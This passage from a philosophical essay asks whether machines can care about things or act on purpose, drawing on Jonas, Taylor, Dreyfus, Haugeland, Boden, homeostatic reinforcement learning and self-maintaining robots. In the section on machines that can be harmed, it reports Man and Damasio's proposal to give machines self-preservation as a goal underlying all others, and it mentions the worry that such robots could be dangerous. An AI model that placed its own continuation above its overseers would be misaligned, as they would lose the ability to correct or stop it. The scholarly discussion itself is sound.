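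Jonas didn't think physics could reveal this concern; he thought we can see it because we are alive ourselves. A being that knew all the laws of physics and nothing else would see atoms come together and drift apart, without seeing that some of them made up an individual with something at stake.

Sachs agrees with Jonas about cybernetics but not about science in general. In recent theoretical biology, an organism is a system whose parts maintain one another while energy and matter flow through it. For example, the heart pumps the blood that keeps the vessels alive, and the vessels supply the heart with the blood it needs to survive. A thermostat's feedback regulates the room's temperature but doesn't build or repair the thermostat. Sachs argues that this kind of organisation explains an organism's needs without appealing to what being alive is like. This makes Jonas's contrast more precise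 but weakens the case against machines in general, because the account depends on how parts sustain one another, not on what they are made of.

Being alive doesn't seem to be enough for action either. A maple tree needs water, and drought is bad for it, but hardly anyone thinks it grows its roots on purpose.

### The payroll and the cat

*The concept of a person* (Taylor, 2012), an essay first published in 1985, contrasts two conceptions of a person. The first emphasises the power to represent the world and make plans, which a machine might well have. Charles Taylor prefers the second, on which agents are beings for whom things have significance, a requirement that excludes the maple tree.

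His example is a computer working out a payroll. It is doing that only because people use it that way, and if somebody ran the same program to calculate pi, it would be calculating pi. But a cat stalks a bird whatever people think or want, because the bird matters to the cat.

The computer's lack here is closest to a lack of feeling, in the broad sense of wanting some things and disliking others. For persons, Taylor also requires a sense of themselves as agents and the capacity to feel things like shame. A cook's shame at having served guests a bad soup depends on her standing with other people and on a shared language for judging how to live, which a cat doesn't have. But the soup argument is about acting on purpose, and for that it should be enough that things matter to an agent in the way they matter to a cat.

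The payroll example works well for machines that only handle symbols, for much the same reason as Dennett's coin tester in Panama, but less well for kitchen robots. The rating robot would bring the stock up to 8 g of salt even if its owner had forgotten about it, so what it does doesn't depend entirely on its users. Taylor could reply that the river also reaches the sea without anyone's help, and that the robot is like the river because nothing matters to it either. That may be right, but the payroll example doesn't show it.

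### The box in the pen

Hubert Dreyfus thought that machines without needs couldn't even behave intelligently. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked four assumptions behind AI research. Hooke, in *Heidegger’s Concept of Understanding*, lists them as biological, psychological, epistemological and ontological. Dreyfus argued that human intelligence depends instead on having a body with needs, because needs make some things relevant and others not.

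John Haugeland, a philosopher whom Dreyfus influenced, explains the problem of relevance in an interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis, 2006). His example is the sentence "The box was in the pen". A human translator knows that a box won't usually fit inside a fountain pen, so the pen must be a playpen. A computer could store the sizes of boxes and pens, but it would also have to work out that size was relevant. If the previous sentence was about missing microfilm, the box might be small enough to fit in a fountain pen. The number of combinations of facts soon becomes too large to search.

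Dreyfus answered that people don't have to search, because their needs and concerns have already organised the world for them. A hungry cook notices the pot and the onions without first ruling out the number of tiles on the wall as irrelevant. Her needs also aren't a fixed list of targets. Dreyfus argued that we often find out what we needed only when we get it. A man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he didn't need before. Similarly, the cook might feel that the soup lacks something, try a little lemon, and only then realise that she wanted it sharper. The rating robot's goal, by contrast, is set before it starts: a high score.

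Dreyfus and Jonas both held that machines lack a living body. Jonas thought machines needed one to have purposes, while Dreyfus thought they needed one to cope with the world.

Recent evidence counts against Dreyfus's claim. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) gave ChatGPT another of Haugeland's examples: "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." ChatGPT correctly identified the raincoat as the wet thing. Researchers who had long used ambiguous sentences like this to test machines for common sense now accept that language models have passed their test, although others doubt that it ever measured common sense.

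A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the models learned what is relevant from text by people who had bodies and needs. That is plausible, but it differs from Dreyfus's original argument that a machine without needs would fail at everyday tasks. If a machine can succeed by learning what is relevant from people's writing, we can no longer judge from its success or failure whether anything matters to it.

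### Giving a damn

In 1979, when AI programs still handled everyday language badly, Haugeland wrote that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes, retells one of his examples. A dog frightened his friend's pet rat, which ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She "sheepishly" let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest being simple, stupid or bashful, and to choose the right one, a translator has to understand that the incident was embarrassing. Haugeland thought that understanding this required a sense of self that embarrassment could threaten.

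Lemelin denies that language models understand anything, because they don't care. But Lemelin accepts that they now meet the other conditions Haugeland set for understanding language. They respond consistently, use background knowledge and anticipate how a story might develop.

Lemelin holds that caring changes what the other abilities are, so engineers couldn't simply add it to a system that already did everything else. A person reading a story doesn't just have a fuller form of an ability shared with a model processing it. On Lemelin's reading, Haugeland would say that only the person understands, whereas people often say that humans and machines might both understand in different ways, as birds and aeroplanes both fly.

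This kind of caring is demanding. Lemelin describes a biologist who checks results that don't fit and is prepared to give up the discipline's whole framework if it stops working, even though the biologist's identity depends on it. Haugeland calls this taking responsibility, and it has little to do with staying alive. The "death" that concerns him is the collapse of a way of making sense of the world. Solms and colleagues borrow his phrase for a simulated agent that has to meet its needs to survive, but that agent wouldn't meet his standard.

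In the interview, Haugeland connects responsibility with the ability to refuse. He says people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, but a computer can't refuse to run whatever program has the highest priority. In *Rage against the machine*, Noë similarly claims that to think is to resist and that no machine does so.

Suppose the head chef orders a cook to put peanuts in an allergic guest's soup, and the cook refuses. Someone might say that she is just following a higher-priority rule, such as "don't poison the guests". Haugeland calls this sort of suggestion "absurd, and even vile", because he thinks she is deciding who she is and not just obeying another rule. But a robot could also refuse. Haugeland would say that the robot's refusal came from its program, and a critic would answer that the cook's came from her upbringing. Calling the suggestion vile doesn't explain what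 makes her refusal different.

Responsibility is also too strict a requirement for intentional action. Taylor's cat can't take responsibility for anything, but it is surely stalking the bird on purpose. Haugeland was mainly asking what it takes to understand language and do science, so he could be right about both without giving the soup argument much support.

### Boden's indifferent computer

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who worked on AI for decades, argued that robots won't take over because they don't care about anything. *Robot says* (Boden, 2018) begins with Henry James's story *The Beast in the Jungle*. Its protagonist, John Marcher, believes something sets him apart from everyone else, but doesn't know what. He finally learns that nobody has ever really mattered to him, including a woman he has treated considerately for years. Boden remarks that this sets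 him apart from other people but not from AI systems.

Her explanation combines several of the candidates. One is life, since she holds that needs belong to living organisms and that ascribing them to artefacts makes no sense. Another is feeling. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her description of a computer's goals as "empty of feeling". The program AlphaGo felt no satisfaction when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, whereas Garry Kasparov was devastated when a computer beat him at chess in 1997.

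Boden also stresses social needs. She uses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's five levels of need, which run from food and shelter through safety, love and esteem to self-fulfilment. She thinks everything people care about ultimately rests on such needs, though many particular goals come from their culture.

Harvey (2024) says that AI researchers have so far mostly built tools for people to use, and that these tools have no motivations of their own. This is a more limited claim than Boden's about artefacts, because it describes how people have approached AI and leaves open what they might build with a different approach.

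In *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018), a blog post about Boden's essay, Rhys Taylor asks why a future AI couldn't have needs and points out that needing something isn't the same as wanting it. A machine that made copies of itself would need energy and protection whether or not it wanted them. The step robot already needs electricity in premise 2's sense of "need". Even if Boden reserves the word "need" for living things, that wouldn't show that only living things can care.

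The social part of Boden's explanation doesn't generalise well either. A child who grew up alone on an island might have strange motives, but would surely have more of them than a computer does. Machines can also talk to people and to each other. Anyone who says this isn't really social because the machines don't care about it is assuming what Boden needs to prove.

That leaves feeling, which is probably what most people have in mind when they say that a computer doesn't care. The feeling of hunger either helps cause the cook to look for food or it doesn't. If it does, it is a natural cause, and it may be possible to reproduce it in a machine. If it doesn't, she would have gone to the kitchen without it, so it can't explain why she went.

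Boden could accept the first option and still exclude the kitchen robots. As Searle argued about intentionality, something can have natural causes even if a program isn't enough to produce it. Feeling might depend on chemistry that no computer has. But that would be a discovery about what feelings require, and it wouldn't establish Boden's conclusion about artefacts in general.

The second option is worse for her. If hunger has no effect on what anyone does, a cook without it would make the same soup, apparently for the same reasons. It is hard to see why a feeling that only accompanies an action should make the difference between acting and merely moving, though someone could still insist that only the cook who felt hungry was acting on purpose.

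### Does a robot vacuum cleaner get hungry?

Some readers of Boden's lecture argued about a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low. One reader thought this was exactly like a person looking for food when hungry. Another objected that, by the same reasoning, a rock rolling downhill wants to reach the bottom. A thermostat doesn't want the room to be warmer, and a lamp doesn't want to shine when somebody presses the switch. The vacuum cleaner is a clever arrangement of switches like these, so it "wants" to recharge only metaphorically.

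The vacuum cleaner's defender accepted the comparison with the rock. Rocks, thermostats, vacuum cleaners and people all tend towards certain states, but differ in what determines them. Physics determines where the rock ends up. Natural selection gave dogs a system that makes them eat, and people can also set themselves arbitrary goals, such as getting fit, that override hunger. A person sets the thermostat's temperature and decides how much charge the vacuum cleaner should have, but the vacuum cleaner itself generates the further goal of getting to the charger.

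Neither side's argument quite succeeds. A system made of switches might still want something, just as a brain made of neurons does. But if even a rock has something like a want, the fact that the vacuum cleaner has one too doesn't show that it acts on purpose.

Another participant suggested that caring involves weighing goals against each other. In a much-repeated story, a digger wasp drags its prey to the entrance of its nest and goes inside to check it. If an experimenter moves the prey a few inches in the meantime, the wasp drags the prey back and checks the nest again. It will do this over and over while its young go unfed. By this standard, the wasp doesn't care about feeding its young, but a mammal that gives up a meal to protect its young does care.

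This test is more useful because a machine could pass or fail it. A thermostat has nothing to weigh. A vacuum cleaner that always returned to its charger at 15% would fail, but one that risked running out of charge to clean up broken glass might pass. But weighing goals is what a preference ordering does. If that is all caring takes, a slightly improved rating robot could care about soup, which Jonas, Taylor, Haugeland and Boden would deny.

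### What if the machine has what it seems to lack?

According to all these arguments, acting on purpose requires something that machines lack. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call this kind of argument a move in the "Game of Lacks". They defend the view that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, and they reply to such arguments in several ways.

The most surprising response is to reverse the argument. Suppose we believe that Smith shot Jones. A sceptic replies that the murderer must have owned a gun and Smith doesn't own one, so Smith is innocent. If Smith has signed a confession, and the sceptic's only evidence is that most people in the area don't own guns, we should conclude that Smith does own one. But if the police have searched Smith's house and the records of local gun shops and found nothing, and our only evidence is that he owed Jones money, we should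 reconsider whether he did it. Both sides agree that the murderer owned a gun but disagree about which other belief to give up.

Someone who was sure that a robot made soup on purpose, and that this required caring, could conclude that the robot cares. Cappelen and Dever think that we can observe ChatGPT answering questions, and that this is strong evidence for other mental abilities. But we have no such clear evidence that a robot makes soup on purpose. We can see the step robot put salt in the soup, but Alexander's blue-minimizing robot showed how easily we mistake a trigger for a purpose. The case for the rating robot is better, but whether it acts on purpose is still in dispute.

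Cappelen and Dever are right, though, that the sceptic needs evidence too. A feeling that machines don't care about things wouldn't outweigh a good case that one was acting on purpose.

They also suggest that a machine may have what it supposedly lacks, but in an unfamiliar form. For example, they argue that ChatGPT has the aim of telling the truth because it learned from text by people who mostly had that aim. ChatGPT didn't get the aim from evolution, as a heart did, or from a designer's plan, as an orange juicer did, but they think there are other ways to get one. Even if they are right, having an aim isn't enough for premise 1, because a heart has the aim of circulating blood in this sense, even though blood doesn't matter to it.

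Their remaining reply is that the missing thing isn't necessary. They recommend checking whether a proposed requirement would exclude creatures that clearly have the ability in question. Taylor's cat counts against requiring responsibility in this way. They leave open whether we should also consider imaginary beings such as ghosts and angels. A ghost in a story can throw a saucepan on purpose without a metabolism, so the idea of action doesn't seem to include life. Jonas could answer that there are no ghosts, and that he was explaining what purposes depend on in the real world.

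### Three cooks

Premise 2 is that ends in the kitchen matter because of needs and tastes. The same method works on it, with people as the test cases.

A cook who has lost her sense of smell can't tell whether her soup has enough thyme, and the soup gives her little pleasure, because smell contributes much of what we call flavour. She measures the thyme carefully and asks a friend to try the soup. Her own liking for thyme isn't guiding her, but she is obviously seasoning the soup on purpose.

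A defender of premise 2 could say that even the hired cook who dislikes soup has to eat, and that she works for wages that buy food. But we can remove that connection too by supposing that she is rich and keeps the job because she is proud of her work, or because she promised the owner she would stay until spring.

The third cook is fasting until sunset and makes soup for her children's lunch. She badly needs food, but if that need guided her, she would eat the soup herself. Nobody would doubt that she is making lunch on purpose, even though she is acting against her hunger and won't even taste the soup for salt.

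Boden's own essay has a similar case, in which a man queuing for rye bread might be hungry, but might also want to impress a guest with his sandwiches, test the bread for poison, put it in a still life, use it in a religious ritual or set a record by eating 50 loaves. Boden would say that these goals also rest on needs, because people need esteem and self-fulfilment. If "need" is that broad, almost any goal will satisfy one, and premise 2 becomes true but uninformative. If she means that a person's goals developed out of more basic needs, so did the step robot's, since its makers built it because people have to eat. The difference between the cook and the robot must be that the cook's goals are connected with her own needs, but the fasting cook's need for food isn't why she makes lunch.

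A premise about needs and tastes is therefore too narrow. Each of the three cooks cares about something that making the soup helps with, such as a friend's dinner, her reputation, a promise or her children. This suggests a weaker premise, that to make soup on purpose, an agent must care about something that making the soup serves. The agent needn't care about eating the soup, or even about the soup itself.

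John Marcher meets this requirement. Boden compares him to a computer because no one really mattered to him, but he was still considerate on purpose for years. The extraordinary fate he expected did matter to him.

A cook can care without feeling anything at the time. A severely depressed father may feel nothing as he heats soup for his daughter, and may say that nothing matters any more. But if she were allergic to one of the ingredients, he would leave it out, and if the soup ran short, he would give her his share. It seems more accurate to say that he still cares about her than that he has stopped acting on purpose. Boden could reply that he cares only because he has had feelings for her and could have them again, and that no computer has had or could have such feelings.

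The weaker premise fits all these cases, but they don't prove it. (It also doesn't cover everything people do on purpose, since Anscombe's idle hummer isn't serving any end.) Every person in the examples cares about something, so the examples can show that a particular need or taste isn't necessary, but not what would happen if someone cared about nothing. List would say that such an agent could still act intentionally if it had goals and beliefs that controlled what it did. But it is hard to imagine someone making soup for a reason when neither the soup nor anything it might lead to mattered to them. That may be because caring is part of acting on purpose, or only because all the agents we know well are people and animals.

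Anyone who makes the soup argument with the weaker premise has to show that the rating robot cares about nothing at all. It is easy to show that the robot has no stomach and doesn't enjoy soup, but that isn't enough, because the fasting cook isn't eating or enjoying the soup either.

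## Machines with needs of their own

The need robot is a better candidate for caring about something. It will stop working if it fails to keep its battery charge, motor temperature and joint wear within limits. Biologists call this kind of regulation homeostasis. The cook's body also regulates its temperature, blood sugar and salt, and her hunger is part of that process. If needing food is only a matter of such regulation, engineers could build needs into machines, and several groups have tried.

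### Turning a need into a reward

A thermostat regulates temperature but doesn't learn. A machine that learns by trial and error needs a reward, a number whose total over time it learns to maximize. Programmers usually decide what earns the reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the state of the body instead. They wanted to avoid the circular reasoning in theories of animal learning, which say that animals seek reward and define reward as whatever animals seek.

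They developed the theory for animals, but it works just as well for a battery. The drive is the distance between a condition's present level, h, and its ideal level or set point, h\*. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it brings about. In the simplest version, with one condition,

drive = |h\* − h|

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the need robot's battery has a set point of 80, and the robot gains 20 units of charge.

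| Charge before | Charge after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 70 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 80 | 100 | 0 | 20 | −20 |

The same 20 units can be good, useless or bad, depending on the robot's state. Likewise, a bowl of soup is worth more to someone who hasn't just eaten one.

The simple version doesn't get hunger quite right, though. It gives the robot 20 for going from 30 to 50 as well as for going from 50 to 70, whereas food is worth more to an animal the hungrier it is. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula allows for this, and for several needs at once:

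drive = (Σ<sub>i</sub> |h<sub>i</sub>\* − h<sub>i</sub>|<sup>n</sup>)<sup>1/m</sup>, with n > m > 1

If n is 4, m is 2, and battery charge is the only need, the drive is the square of the charge's distance from 80. Charging from 50 to 70 then gives a reward of 900 − 100 = 800, while charging from 30 to 50 gives 2,500 − 900 = 1,600.

A large unmet need also reduces the reward for meeting another. If the motor's temperature is 40 units from its set point, going from 50 to 70 brings a reward of only about 233 instead of 800, so the robot may do better to cool down first. Similarly, an animal short of calcium has less appetite for phosphorus.

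Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximizes this reward also minimizes its deviations from the set point over time. This holds only if the agent gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Otherwise only the first and last levels would matter, and a robot that let its battery fall to 5 before recharging to 80 would score as well as one that stayed at 80 throughout.

Unlike a thermostat, such an agent can act before anything goes wrong. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals got a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agents also learned to warm up at the signal, because that kept them closer to the set point. A need robot could likewise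 learn to charge before a busy evening.

### Taste as a forecast

The theory also tries to explain why food is rewarding as soon as an animal eats it, even though digestion is slow. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste and smell to estimate what the food will do for their bodies. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but not one that put the same amount straight into their stomachs. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes as if it contains calories but doesn't.

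*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt. It argues that the reward from a nutrient, and so how much an animal learns from getting it, should depend on the animal's appetite for it. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* takes the same approach to eating over longer periods.

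If this is right, the cook's liking for salty soup is partly a prediction about her own body, though it is less obvious what a liking for thyme predicts. The "needs and tastes" in the soup argument would then be more closely related than they look.

### Di Paolo's light-seeking robots

In 2000 Ezequiel Di Paolo tried a different kind of internal condition in simulated robots, each steered towards a light by a small network of artificial neurons. Di Paolo used artificial evolution, which tests many designs and varies the best ones, to find networks that guided the robot to the light while keeping each neuron's firing rate within limits. Whenever a neuron's firing rate went outside those limits, its connections changed until the rate came back.

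Di Paolo then inverted the robots' visual field. This disrupted their steering, which pushed their neurons out of bounds and set off changes in their connections. Some of the robots recovered and approached the light again, though they had never faced this problem during their evolution.

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, extended the design to preferences that last a while but can change, like a person's habitual posture or liking for spicy food. Their robot had two lights to choose from, and each neuron had a separate safe range for approaching each light. Over 100 trials, the robot went to light B for about the first 25 and to light A for about the next 35, then switched again.

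To find out what caused these choices, they restarted the robot from internal states saved during the series, with the lights in many different positions. From one state it went to B almost wherever the lights were, ignoring A even when A was directly in front of it. From a state close to a switch, its choice depended on where the lights were. The robot therefore had something like a preference, firm at some times and weak at others, although its program contained no instruction to prefer either light.

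The same paper describes a robot that its designers built as a warning. It caught falling circles or diamonds, depending on an outside signal, and succeeded more than 85% of the time. The designers then added a two-neuron circuit that generated the signal internally, so that the robot seemed to set its own goals. Di Paolo and Iizuka point out that the circuit could just as well have controlled the robot remotely from another room.

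That comparison seems to count against the need robot, which has a separate routine for working out its most pressing need. But the routine's being separate can't be the whole problem. The hypothalamus, a small region of the brain, does much to regulate hunger, and nobody concludes that the cook's hunger belongs to her hypothalamus rather than to her.

Di Paolo and Iizuka admit that their second design has faults too. The safe ranges are arbitrary, and light matters to the robot only because artificial evolution rewarded robots for approaching it. Light does not sustain the neurons the way food sustains an animal.

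### Machines that can be harmed

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) start from the usual idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals these are. They propose that a machine should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, underlying all its other goals. To have this goal, the machine has to be vulnerable and able to detect threats to itself. They look to soft robotics for the materials, citing examples such as electronic skins that detect and locate damage and circuits that heal themselves.

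Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes feelings as signals that something needs repair. Man and Damasio say cautiously that their machines would show "equivalents to feeling" and might, under certain conditions, gain a source of motivation akin to feeling.

Man, Damasio and Neven later tried the idea in software (*Need is All You Need*, 2022). They object that earlier "homeostatic" systems merely kept an arbitrary number within a range, and that nothing happened to the system's own workings if the number went wrong. They instead built a neural network that classified pictures of handwritten digits and whose answers could affect its own learning rate, which controls how much the network adjusts after each example. If the rate is too low, the network can't keep up with changes, and if it is too high, learning becomes erratic.

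1. Digits from 0 to 4 lower the learning rate by a fixed step, and digits from 5 to 9 raise it.
2. After every 100 pictures, the network classifies a digit and can accept or reject its effect.
3. It tests a copy of itself on up to 100 recent pictures at the changed rate, and another copy at the present rate.
4. If the changed rate gives better accuracy, it accepts the digit.

The researchers then made the network's environment unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that every picture of a 0 might suddenly count as a 9. They compared the network with one whose learning rate was constant and one whose rate drifted at random, and ran each 20 times.

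With no swaps, the constant network was the most accurate, and the homeostatic network was only slightly less accurate than it at up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one for every 100 pictures, the constant network did little better than guessing, while the homeostatic network kept improving. When calm periods alternated with periods of frequent swaps, the homeostatic network raised its learning rate quickly once swaps became frequent but lowered it slowly afterwards.

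This shows that self-regulation can be useful, but not that a need made it useful. Man and colleagues didn't compare their network with the standard methods that adjust learning rates automatically. The network also seems less vulnerable than they suggest. They compare it to someone who has to tell coffee from beer because each drink affects how alert they are. But someone who mistakes beer for coffee still gets the effects of beer. In their published pseudocode, the effect depends on the network's guess, so a network that mistakes a 3 for an 8 gets the effect of an 8. The network's measure of its own condition is its accuracy at sorting digits, which is the job its makers gave it.

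### Robots that eat

Other engineers have built robots that need actual food. The robot EcoBot-II got all its power from microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and generate electricity. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) compared sugar, fruit and dead flies as fuel, measuring how much of the available energy the cells turned into electricity. In endurance tests the robot ran for 12 days.

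Its successor, EcoBot-III, had an artificial gut. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues designed it to collect food and water, digest the food and get rid of the waste. According to Scientific American, removing the waste kept it from poisoning the bacteria. The robot ran for seven days on sludge before a mechanical failure.

These robots are closer to living things than a robot with a charger is. But the bacteria do the metabolising, and the bacteria die if they starve. Hans Jonas, who thought metabolism was what made anything matter to an organism, could say that EcoBot-III contains living things but is not itself alive. And although it feeds itself, Ieropoulos describes it as performing "the task we design it to do".

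### Concerns with and without feeling

Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, think that things can matter to a program without a body. In their sense, an agent has a concern about something if it recognises how that thing bears on its goals, given its abilities and how its surroundings work. The concern is "cold" if the agent only has this information, and "phenomenal" if it also feels the thing's importance. For example, a parent who notices that the children are home learns a fact and feels something about it, while a cold version would include only the fact.

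They imagine a robot that welds panels to car doors and then fits the doors to cars. At first it only carries out instructions. Then it observes its own behaviour, works out what it seems to be aiming at, and learns what each of its actions requires and changes. If the welding station breaks, the robot recognises this as bad, because it can't reach its goals without the station. It doesn't see a damaged engine as bad, because engines have nothing to do with those goals.

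The researchers tested the cold part in a simulated world with three blocks and four places on a table. One component stacked the blocks from 120 starting arrangements, with no representation of a goal. Another component monitored the runs and identified what was true at the end of every run but not always true. From this it inferred that the goal was to have A on B, B on C and nothing on A. It also inferred that B had to go on C before A went on B, and it could explain each move by what that move made possible. Given these findings, a planning program cut out wasted moves.

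The method can wrongly identify a by-product as a goal. Botelho and colleagues acknowledge that having nothing on A may just be a result of stacking the blocks, and they suggest experiments to tell by-products from goals. If the step robot observed itself this way, it might notice that every run ended with hot soup and a dirty spoon, and conclude that it was aiming at both.

They also say that it doesn't matter whether the agent really has the goals it discovers, as long as it sees itself as having them. This is a strange view of caring, because a cook could look through her old shopping lists, infer that she loves leeks, and be wrong. They do require an agent to adopt the goals it discovers and let them shape its later behaviour, which is an improvement, but an agent could do that with any goal it happened to infer.

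In another way, their standard is too strict. They deny that robots that learn to keep themselves running have concerns, because those robots couldn't say what is important to them. But Charles Taylor's cat couldn't say either, and the bird surely matters to it. They accept that only an agent with feelings could have concerns comparable to ours, and leave feelings to later research.

### Who chose the set point?

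Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argue that any meaning a designer builds into a machine is arbitrary for the machine itself. An engineer chose 80 as the battery's set point, for example, but could have chosen 30. Botelho and colleagues reply that simple organisms didn't create the physical forces that move them either.

A better reply is that set points can be wrong. Keramati and Gutkin note that an organism whose body temperature passes 45°C can never recover. If evolution had produced an animal with a set point of 46°C, regulating its temperature perfectly would have killed it. Similarly, if an engineer set the battery's set point at 2, the robot would soon get stuck on its way to the charger, so 2 would be a bad set point for keeping the robot running, whatever the engineer thought.

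Not every set point is like this. The safe ranges in Di Paolo and Iizuka's robot could have been different without endangering the robot. The 8 g of salt that the rating robot aims for can be wrong, but only because the diners might not like it. So whether a set point helps keep the machine going matters more than who chose it.

### When the energy runs out

Calling a number "energy" doesn't make it a need, any more than calling part of a program a desire makes it one. Keramati and Gutkin ran 100,000 simulated agents for 1,500 steps each, starting 30 units from the set point, and none strayed more than 61 units from it. They offer this as an explanation of how animals could learn to avoid dangerous states without first experiencing them, but nothing would have happened to a simulated agent that had strayed further.

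Two designs from 2026 differ in whether the agent has needs. The agent in *Active Inference* has only preferences. It chooses between the arms of a T-shaped maze, where it may find cheese or get a shock, and it can look at a cue first. Its "desire" for cheese is a high probability that its model assigns in advance to observing cheese, and it picks actions that should make its observations match its model. Going without cheese doesn't deplete anything in the agent. The simulated agent that Solms and colleagues built has needs and "dies" if it fails to meet them. But it dies only because the program includes a rule for when it does, and its death doesn't harm the computer.

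A physical robot stops when its battery runs out. The usual objection is that somebody can recharge it the next day, whereas a starved cook stays dead. But a need can matter even if failing to meet it isn't final. If doctors could revive anyone who had starved, the cook would still need lunch and would still make it on purpose. A defender of the soup argument will probably answer that lunch would still matter to the cook because going without it would still feel bad.

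### Regulation without feeling

The cook's body regulates much of itself without her feeling anything. Her kidneys adjust the salt in her blood all day, and she doesn't do that on purpose. If this can happen without anything mattering to her, a robot could presumably regulate itself without anything mattering to it. Man and Damasio's view allows for this, since they call feelings the mental expression of the body's state "in organisms capable of mental states". Adding a set point to a robot doesn't show that it is capable of mental states.

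The need robot's battery drive differs from the cook's kidneys, however. Her kidneys work regardless of her plans, whereas her thirst affects what she does, what she notices and what she is willing to put off. The robot's drive is more like thirst in this respect, because it affects everything the robot does and makes charging compete with cooling down. But it does only a few of the things that thirst does, so even a functionalist needn't call it thirst.

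None of these experiments could show whether such a drive involves any feeling, because the researchers measured accuracy, firing rates, choices between lights and days of operation. Botelho and colleagues acknowledge that no test yet exists for whether a program has concerns of its own. Still, the example of the depressed father heating his daughter's soup suggests that things could matter to a robot even if it felt nothing.

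### What soup is worth to the need robot

Even if the need robot really does care about its battery, that does not make it care about soup. Suppose its set point is 80 and making a pot of soup uses 10 units of charge. Under the simple formula, cooking earns the robot −10 whether its charge is at 80 or 50, and at 50 it could earn 30 by going to the charger instead. If the drive alone guided it, the robot would never cook.

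Its owner could change that by giving it 30 units of charge for every pot. Suppose the robot counts a reward that comes one step later at nine-tenths of its value. At 50, it would lose 10 by cooking and then gain 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the charge, for a net gain of 17. At 80, it would lose 10 by cooking and another 0.9 × 10 = 9 when the charge took it from 70 to 100, for a total loss of 19. Even if it could stop charging at 80, it would lose 1 overall, because the 10 it regained would count as only 9. So this robot would cook only when its battery was low.

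A robot that makes soup to get charge would be in much the same position as the hired cook who dislikes soup and works for her wages. If charge matters to the robot, it meets the weaker premise that an agent must care about something the soup serves. If the owner gave it charge only for soup that the diners enjoyed, it would also have a reason to add 3 g of salt to the salted stock rather than 8 g. But the salt would matter to it only as a way of getting charge, and it would stop trying to please anyone if the owner forgot to check whether the diners enjoyed the soup.

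Man and colleagues raise the worry that self-preserving robots could be dangerous, and recall the 2019 proposal's suggestion to give machines more feelings so that they can understand the feelings of others and have empathy. A robot like that might make soup because someone else is hungry, as the fasting cook does. Their digit-sorting network has no such feelings or empathy.

Another way to give a robot a stake in soup is to have it run on soup. An EcoBot that did so would need soup as directly as the cook does. On Keramati and Gutkin's theory, it could even have something like taste, if a sensor estimated how much power each spoonful would give. But if the bacteria that power it did best on unsalted soup, it would leave out the salt to suit its own taste rather than the diners'.

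## Machines that learn what people like

The rating robot seasons the soup to suit the diners, as a cook does when she uses less salt for a guest who likes bland food. A robot that ran on unsalted soup would instead season it to suit itself. Engineers have made much more progress on machines that serve people's preferences than on machines with needs of their own. But a cook might cater to a guest's tastes out of kindness, for money, or because she shares them, and the guest can't tell which by tasting the soup. A machine might cater to those tastes without wanting anything.

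### Learning from comparisons

Most diners find it easier to say which of two soups they prefer than to give each a mark out of ten. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. If soups A and B have scores r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, the chance that a diner prefers A is

1/(1 + exp(−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)))

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

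Suppose soup A holds 8 g of salt and soup B holds 13 g, and the rating robot has no idea which people prefer. It could learn like this:

1. Both soups start with a score of 0, so the model gives A a 50% chance.
2. The first diner chooses A. The robot raises A's score and lowers B's, each by 0.4 times the chance it had given to the choice the diner didn't make. That is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which puts the soups 0.4 apart and gives A a 60% chance.
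3. The second diner also chooses A. The model half expected this, so each score moves by only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and A's chance rises to 67%.
4. The third diner chooses B. That is more of a surprise, so each score moves back by 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.27, and A's chance falls to 55%.

With enough diners and smaller steps, the scores settle where the predicted share of diners choosing each soup matches the actual share. If 73 of every 100 diners choose soup A, its score ends up about 1 point higher than the other soup's.

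The scores also predict preferences between soups that nobody has compared. If A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, the model predicts that 88% of diners will prefer A to C. This works only if the choices fit on a single scale. Suppose 60% of diners prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, which can happen even when each diner's preferences are consistent. The model's best fit then gives all three soups the same score. The scores are also less reliable when data are sparse. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026), which proposes a test of taste, meaning the ability to judge quality, uses Bradley–Terry to rank items only where the average item has been compared with at least three others.

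A score difference of 1 can also hide disagreement among diners. Every diner might choose soup A about 73 times in 100, or 73 out of 100 diners might always choose A while the other 27 never do. The robot could find out which by asking the same people again. If it serves A to everyone, it may give 27 in every 100 people the soup they like less. And because only differences count, the robot can't tell from the scores whether either soup is any good.

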